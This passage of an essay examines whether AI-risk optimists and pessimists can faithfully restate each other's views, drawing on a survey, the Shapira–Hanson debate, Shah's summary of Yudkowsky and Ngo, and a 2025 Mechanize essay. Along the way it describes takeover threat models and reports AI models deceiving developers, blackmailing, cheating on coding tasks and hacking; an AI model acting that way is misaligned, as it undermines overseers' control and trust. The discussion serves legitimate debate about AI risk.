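Familiarity was most closely related to views on turning AI off. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But even the strongest correlation, −0.30, accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity hardly predicted whether people thought researchers should be concerned.

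The ten or so safety researchers may explain much of the pattern, since they knew the concepts better and were far more worried than anyone else. A small group can produce a weak correlation across a whole sample even if familiarity is unrelated to worry among everyone else. Field could check this by repeating the analysis without them.

### Ignorance, selection or reasonable neglect

Field argues that researchers might not know the safety literature because public debate often presents a cartoonish version of the worry, with killer robots from films, and even experts rarely discuss the technical work. Someone who has seen only this version has good reason to reject it, but would do badly at imitating a serious pessimist.

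The collaboration shows that ignorance of the pessimists' case cannot fully explain optimists' scepticism. Its optimists read that case, put questions to its supporters and listed instrumental convergence among its best arguments, but their estimates of the risk stayed near 0.1%. They were mostly superforecasters rather than machine-learning researchers, so ignorance may still explain more of the scepticism in Field's sample.

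Worried people may seek out the arguments, which would produce the same correlation. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to answer his survey.

A third possibility is that some researchers heard a summary, judged it weak and sensibly spent their time on something else. Nobody can study every warning, and an engineer who thinks present methods will never produce human-level AI has little reason to learn what goals such an AI would have. If the engineer is wrong about present methods, learning about instrumental convergence would not correct the mistake.

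Knowing a term is also different from understanding the idea. Most respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. Some of them had evidently reached that conclusion without being familiar with the term. Field did not ask anyone to explain the argument, so some respondents who knew the term may not have been able to explain it.

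In Field's data, people who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced topic in machine learning, were also more likely to agree that human-level AI or better is too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, slightly stronger than the one between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated. Safety researchers may have less need to know about Markov random fields, so it would be just as hasty for an optimist to conclude, by Field's reasoning, that some pessimism comes from ignorance of machine learning.

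Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking new doctoral students how worried they are about AI, randomly offering some of them a course on the case for AI risk, and asking again a year later. If ignorance is the main cause of optimism, those who took the course should become more worried. If selection is the main cause, the students who were already worried should be the most likely to accept the offer, and the course should have little effect on how worried they are. The researchers could then ask the students who remained optimistic to explain the pessimists' argument and say where they think it fails, and have pessimists judge the explanation without knowing who wrote it. If a student explained the argument well and gave a specific objection, it would be hard to attribute their optimism to ignorance.

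## Public attempts to voice a rival view of AI risk

Some people have tried to voice a rival view in public, where the people who hold it could object. One is Liron Shapira, a pessimist who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. In the summer of 2024 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 over whether an AI could "foom", meaning rapidly improve itself until it overpowered everyone. Shapira announced the recording in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, where he put his estimate of doom at about 50% and called Hanson's, which was below 1%, "shockingly different".

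### Arguing as Robin Hanson

In Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson debate prep* (2024), a 93-minute episode, Shapira argued Hanson's side against David Xu, another pessimist, after studying Hanson's writings and interviews. The episode's description calls this an ideological Turing test and claims that being able to argue for a position "proves that you understand it". Noah Smith's borrowed paragraph of Austrian economics contradicts that claim.

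The exercise lacked most of the features that make such a test informative. Listeners knew who was pretending, and Xu, who could judge whether an argument was hard to answer, was in a poor position to judge whether Hanson would make it. Shapira also aimed to make the strongest possible case against doom, which is closer to steelmanning than to imitation.

Shapira's real debate with Hanson was a better check of his understanding. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira admits that his exercise "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers", even though he had already read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom. He had also recorded a second episode on the points where they differed, Doom Debates' *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* (2024).

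Shapira thought Hanson was unusually hard to imitate. Most of Shapira's guests have only a few beliefs about AI and improvise their answers, so he can improvise them about as well as they can. Hanson's beliefs support one another, and he often answered a question by citing a study.

### Shapira's paraphrases and Hanson's words

Shapira's write-up prints extracts from the debate alongside his account of what Hanson meant, so readers can compare the two. Shapira accurately described the basis of Hanson's forecast. Hanson tracks the share of jobs that computers can do more cheaply than people, and he thought it "not at all crazy" that people would still do some jobs better in 2100.

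Shapira was also fair to Hanson on economic growth, even though this weakened his own objection. He had argued that Hanson's method could not anticipate a sudden change because it extends past trends. Hanson replied that history consists of long periods of roughly steady exponential growth separated by big jumps in the growth rate. Shapira acknowledged that this pattern allows for AI to cause another jump.

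At one point he asked Hanson to approve a summary in which Hanson admitted that his method would miss huge disruptions but would usually be right because they are rare. Hanson did not accept the summary, which left out his main reason for thinking there would be time to react. Hanson said that past accelerations had been visible while they were happening, and that people today track world growth closely enough to notice the next one, which might take about five years rather than a weekend.

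Shapira's account of Hanson's views on culture is less faithful. Hanson thinks culture set humans apart more than brain size did. He defined culture as the capacity to attend to what others do, work out what is worth copying, and copy it successfully. In Shapira's paraphrase, apes would get exponential economic growth if they could only copy each other better. The paraphrase leaves out the second step, which requires judgment, and this makes the view easier to ridicule. But Hanson was partly responsible for the surprise, because he had said that apes could have done science if they had culture.

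Shapira finished with two cruxes: whether a single mind could become vastly better than humans at achieving goals, and whether economic data, such as the rate at which AI takes over jobs, would give enough warning. He presented these as his own opinion, and the write-up does not record Hanson agreeing to them. Elsewhere in the write-up, Shapira calls each one the only difference between himself and Hanson.

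Both cruxes concern what will happen, but Hanson also disagrees with pessimists about what would be bad. In an earlier essay, *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he describes future AIs as our descendants. He expects human values to change greatly even without AI, and later generations to displace earlier ones, perhaps violently. He therefore sees no strong reason to favour biological descendants over artificial ones. A pessimist imitating Hanson could know all his forecasts and still answer wrongly when a judge asked whether it would matter if AIs inherited the world.

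### Seven conditions for doom

Hanson's low estimate rests partly on how many things would have to happen. According to Shapira's list, a weak system must improve itself by many orders of magnitude without anyone noticing and stopping it. It must become capable in many fields, have goals and act on them, stop serving its makers, and come to hold different values from theirs. No other AI can notice and oppose its grab for power.

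Shapira illustrated the reasoning by giving each of the seven conditions a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. He objected that anyone can make a position look unlikely by dividing it into enough conditions, and that these conditions are not independent. If an AI has already improved enormously and has goals that conflict with ours, monitoring has probably failed too.

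Hanson answered that Shapira would have to say what underlying event makes the conditions occur together. Shapira proposes a rapid rise in one general ability, intelligence, within a single machine. Hanson doubts that any such ability can be separated from the capacity of the whole economy.

For the same seven conditions to produce Shapira's 50%, each would need, on average, about a 91% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. To show that they understood Shapira, an optimist posing as him would have to explain why the later conditions become so likely once the first has happened, rather than just recite the list with higher numbers.

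### Hanson's attempts to state the pessimists' case

Hanson restated Shapira's view during the debate as well, with mixed results. When he said that Shapira was trying to "factor this thing out" from the general capacity of the world economy, Shapira replied, "Yeah, exactly". But when he asked whether the main worry was that people might get bad advice from AI advisers, Shapira said no. Hanson then suggested that people might authorise bad projects on an AI's advice. Shapira answered that authorisation would amount to pressing a key, and that the danger lay in what the AI did afterwards.

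Hanson kept describing a world of many competing AIs of similar ability. He pointed out that corporations are already better than any individual at marketing and product design, and that competition keeps them in check. Shapira was imagining a machine far ahead of everyone, which could copy itself a billion times. To state Shapira's worry well, Hanson would have had to reason from a premise he rejects. One LessWrong reader of *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, who was also sceptical of doom, thought Hanson sounded as if he had not skimmed the best-known doom scenarios.

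Before writing *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson had recorded and posted 14 conversations on AI risk because he thought the two sides were talking past each other, so lack of exposure to the pessimists' view is unlikely to explain how he describes it. The essay's main conclusion is that the best single explanation of the disagreement is psychological. Hanson thinks some people "other" AIs more, treating them as an alien group, as others treat foreigners or another race. He thinks such people tend to see AIs as more selfish, more deceptive and better at coordinating a revolt, and he writes that the most worried want AIs "thoroughly brainwashed to love us".

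Pessimists would be unlikely to mistake that for one of their own statements, but it might still explain why they believe what they do. Hanson also explained his own tolerance for unfamiliar minds, and added that having such an explanation did not obviously make him wrong. His evidence about pessimists is that these beliefs tend to occur together, which he thinks would otherwise be puzzling. But Shapira's reply about the seven conditions suggests a simpler explanation. Someone who expects one machine to become vastly more capable than everyone else has reason to worry about deception, monitoring and revolt, whatever they feel about AIs as a group.

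A reader of *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* offered a different correction. Hanson assumes that AIs will have values, but the reader thought pessimists expect a "thoughtless optimization function" with no values, like a swarm of tiny machines that mindlessly copies itself. On this account, pessimists would mourn humanity because its replacement would value nothing. Some pessimists may think so, but Yudkowsky and Soares write about the "motivations and preferences" that develop inside an AI, so an optimist who adopted the reader's correction might describe only some pessimists' views correctly.

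### Whether anyone moved

The two men's estimates were still far apart after the debate. Shapira says he tries only to agree with his guests on the crux, not to convince them. One chapter of his *Rationalist Podcasts Unite* is called "Why guests never change their minds (and the one who did)".

Both men said what would affect their views. Hanson would look more closely if job automation and the revenue of the companies supplying it rose well above trend. Shapira told a LessWrong reader that he would be most likely to lower his estimate if he learned that AI was much further from human intelligence than it seems, perhaps 50 years or more. He might also lower it if governments coordinated a pause, though he thought this would gain only a few years.

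The jobs data could not settle the matter for both Hanson and Shapira. A sharp rise would concern Hanson, but if the figures stayed flat, Shapira could remain worried without contradicting himself, because he expects them to move too late to help.

Shapira put much less effort into voicing some other critics' views. When the same reader suggested that he debate the LessWrong user TurnTrout or the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Shapira summed up their kind of argument as "technically it doesn't have to be" and replied that realistically it would be. This summary makes their case sound like an appeal to mere possibility. But Shah had given reasons to think some safeguards had a fair chance of working, and he expected people to coordinate to avoid the riskiest systems.

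Quintin Pope, another critic of the case for doom, debated Shapira on Twitter in 2023. Shapira later released the recording on *Doom Debates* as "AI Alignment Is Solved?!" and wrote that Pope made it "slightly less impossible" to imagine survival. This is a tiny concession, even if he was not joking. The same archive advertises an episode in which Noah Smith, the critic of ideological Turing tests, explains why his estimate of the probability of doom rose tenfold, so people who argue about the subject in public do sometimes change their views.

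### Rohin Shah's summary and its corrections

Shah was more careful in his own attempt at restatement. After Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, a less pessimistic AI safety researcher, in 2021, Shah drafted a summary of the debate for his *Alignment Newsletter*. On 6 November he emailed the draft to both men and asked whether he had misrepresented them. The published exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky includes the draft, both men's corrections and Shah's replies.

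According to the draft, Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to transform the world must plan by predicting consequences, spotting obstacles and finding ways round them. In the draft's account, he also thinks that developers will eventually produce such systems because they keep selecting for impressive results, but that this selection does not determine what the plans aim at. Most aims would lead to extinction, on this view, because of instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky did not object to the account of planning, but he corrected much of the rest. The table summarizes his main corrections.

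| Shah's draft | Who objected | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| This is Yudkowsky's main argument | Yudkowsky | He chose it to answer Ngo's questions |
| Catastrophe will follow unless we constrain the goals of an AI's plans | Yudkowsky | Catastrophe is the default, and he would not rule out other kinds of solution |
| A limited AI might do alignment research better than people, though this is unlikely | Yudkowsky | It is not plausible, because work that powerful is dangerous however the AI does it |
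| An AI that states plans without acting on them would be a small improvement | Yudkowsky | It would not be a significant one if people used the plans to save the world |
| Ngo hopes that "narrow AI" could help | Ngo | He meant any AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency, including some general ones |
| People would not carry out a narrow AI's destructive plans | Ngo | Plenty of people would |

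Some of these corrections concern emphasis or vocabulary, but the third changes the substance. Shah had made it sound as if Yudkowsky gave Ngo's proposal a small chance, when Yudkowsky thought it was close to a contradiction, like "asking for nonwet water". Shah said he took the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had earlier called the idea one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles". Shah accepted that it was still a miracle. An imitator could fail in the same way by quoting Yudkowsky's words without knowing how much weight to give them.

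The third correction also confused Ngo. He asked whether Yudkowsky was calling the argument implausible or saying that Shah had summarised it badly. Yudkowsky said he meant the argument, and that he would not presume to judge how well it summarised Ngo's position. Judges in an agreement-rating test could easily mix up these two questions and mark down an accurate summary because they dislike its conclusion. Asking only people who hold the position to judge the summary avoids most of this risk.

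Shah then asked whether refuting this argument would change Yudkowsky's overall view a great deal, or whether it was one of several independent reasons for expecting doom. An ordinary test would miss this, because an imitator can repeat an argument perfectly without knowing whether its holder's confidence depends on it. Shah offered to call it simply Yudkowsky's argument "in this particular dialogue" if he could not say.

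Shah revised and published the summary, which the corrections had improved. They also made the disagreement clearer. Shah had thought a major crux was whether a limited AI could do better alignment research than people. After Yudkowsky's correction, the crux became whether any AI could be capable enough to help substantially without already being dangerous. Shah thought this might be possible for a time, because he expected AI to progress gradually from shallow rules of thumb to real planning. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

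Neither side changed its position on this in the emails. But in his draft, Shah began his own comments by declaring "violent agreement" that this kind of planning is a major danger, so his views were closer to Yudkowsky's than Hanson's were to Shapira's. People who already share so many concepts may find it easier to restate each other's views.

Later that day, Yudkowsky told Shah that he thought optimists describe future AI so abstractly that they can picture different systems when answering different questions. He said they imagine an AI that "just helps humans" supplying recipes for nanotechnology when asked whether it would be powerful, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked whether it would be safe. This challenge is useful because an optimist can answer it by describing one system that is both powerful and safe. But like Hanson's theory about othering, it explains why opponents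 are wrong without giving the reasons they would offer for their views.

### Which version of pessimism to imitate

An optimist who wants to restate the pessimists' case must first decide whose version to use. In November 2025, after critics had told the founders of the AI company Mechanize that their work would destroy the world, the founders complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community" (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to a standard statement.

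Barnett and colleagues summarised the book's thesis as the claim that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. This closely matches the passages they quote from the book. One reader who disliked the argument about alien preferences agreed that it was the book's argument, but wished Barnett and colleagues had strengthened it before refuting it. The reader pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, so an AI need not be alien to be a threat.

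Later in the essay, their restatement becomes less accurate. They write that AIs might be "secretly harboring malicious motives", and compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Their earlier summary said that the killing would be a side effect, which requires no malice. They also say that the theory most naturally predicts that we would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone. Yet they quote the book's warning that friendly behaviour reveals little, because developers trained the AI to behave that way. A pessimist judging the essay blind might accept the summary and reject these later passages.

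Their objections are more specific than the ones Rosenberg's optimists tended to give. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which produced people who like ice cream although nobody could have predicted it. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like human learning, and that we can predict its results much as we can predict that a child taught that lending at interest is immoral will probably come to believe it.

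Barnett and colleagues also doubt that engineers will have only one chance to get alignment right. The book argues that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but that those ideas must work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages between these two. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but cannot take over the world. Developers would find problems in AIs at similar stages and could fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

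### The pessimists' replies

Shapira's write-up contains an answer to the complaint that pessimists have no standard text. He reports Yudkowsky's view that pessimists hold a simple default position and can only respond to each doubter's particular objection or write "a giant fractal of counter-arguments". Shapira's version of the default is that we are close to building superintelligent AI but not to knowing how to align or control it. Yudkowsky's first correction to Shah fits his reported view, since he said he would have emphasised different points if asked different questions.

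This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the position harder for an opponent to restate. To imitate Shapira under questioning, an optimist would have to know how he answers dozens of objections, which another pessimist might answer differently.

Barnett and colleagues' more serious charge is that the theory explains evidence only after the fact. Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky on a similar point in 2021 by asking for predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was applying the same standard to two different kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity describes the world, so people can test it by looking for a new planet. Probability theory and calculus are tools for reasoning, he argued, so people should ask whether a particular part of the world fits them.

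Ngo thought this missed his difficulty. "You have the abstraction in your head, and I don't", he wrote. He needed to know whether Yudkowsky's idea of a system that plans by consequences was precise enough to support robust predictions before asking whether AI fitted it. Since Yudkowsky could not easily explain the idea in full, successful predictions would at least show that it was more than a suggestive metaphor. After a long debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo was openly saying that he could not reconstruct his opponent's central idea. He would have failed a blind test, but the result would not have shown whether the fault lay with him or the idea.

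A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* defended the pessimists on different grounds. The commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving developers during training, may not appear until AIs are very capable, so its absence today is not reassuring. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, sceptics often dismiss the experiment as artificial, although the researchers only meant to show that the behaviour is possible.

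The commenter is right that a danger can be real before anyone observes it. But Yudkowsky and Soares also cite present behaviour as evidence, including blackmail by one model and cheating on coding tasks by another. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human faults. Pessimists can give bad behaviour more weight than good without contradicting themselves, because developers train AIs to be friendly and would see friendliness whichever theory was true. But pessimists would still need to say how an AI with alien aims would behave differently from one with human faults.

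The hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, several months after the essay, is hard to reconcile with the essay's confident claim that developers can patch faults as they appear. But people also break rules to solve problems, so the hacking does not show that the agents' aims were alien.

### Optimists who disagree with each other

Pessimists who imitate optimists face the same difficulty. Shapira compares the argument for doom to a train with many stops where people get off. Hanson and Barnett's group both get off before the end, but they would give different reasons.

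| Question | Hanson | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What will AIs value? | Much what we do at first, then their values will drift, as our descendants' would | Roughly what we train them to value |
| What will keep powerful AIs safe? | Law and competition | Repeated testing and correction |
| What do corporations show? | People can live among superintelligences that compete | There are many stages between a tool and a takeover |
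| Where do pessimists go wrong? | They favour humans over AIs and assume too many unlikely events | They rely on theory that nobody can test |

Both expect people to see problems in time to deal with them, and both think developers learn more from working systems than from theories about future ones. A pessimist who used only these shared points might pass for an optimist in general, but not for either one in particular.

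Pessimists differ from one another as much as optimists do. Shapira calls his position similar to Yudkowsky's, but an optimist who learned the case for pessimism from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might sound far too certain to pass for Shapira.

A panel may mistake someone who sincerely holds a position for an impostor if their views are unusual, as seems to have happened in Libresco's tests. For example, judges who knew optimism mainly from Barnett and colleagues' essay might take Hanson for the impostor as soon as he said that he had no strong preference for human descendants over artificial ones. An organiser could solve this by naming one person to imitate and letting that person judge, as Shah did with Yudkowsky and Ngo, but the result would then depend entirely on how one judge felt about the wording.
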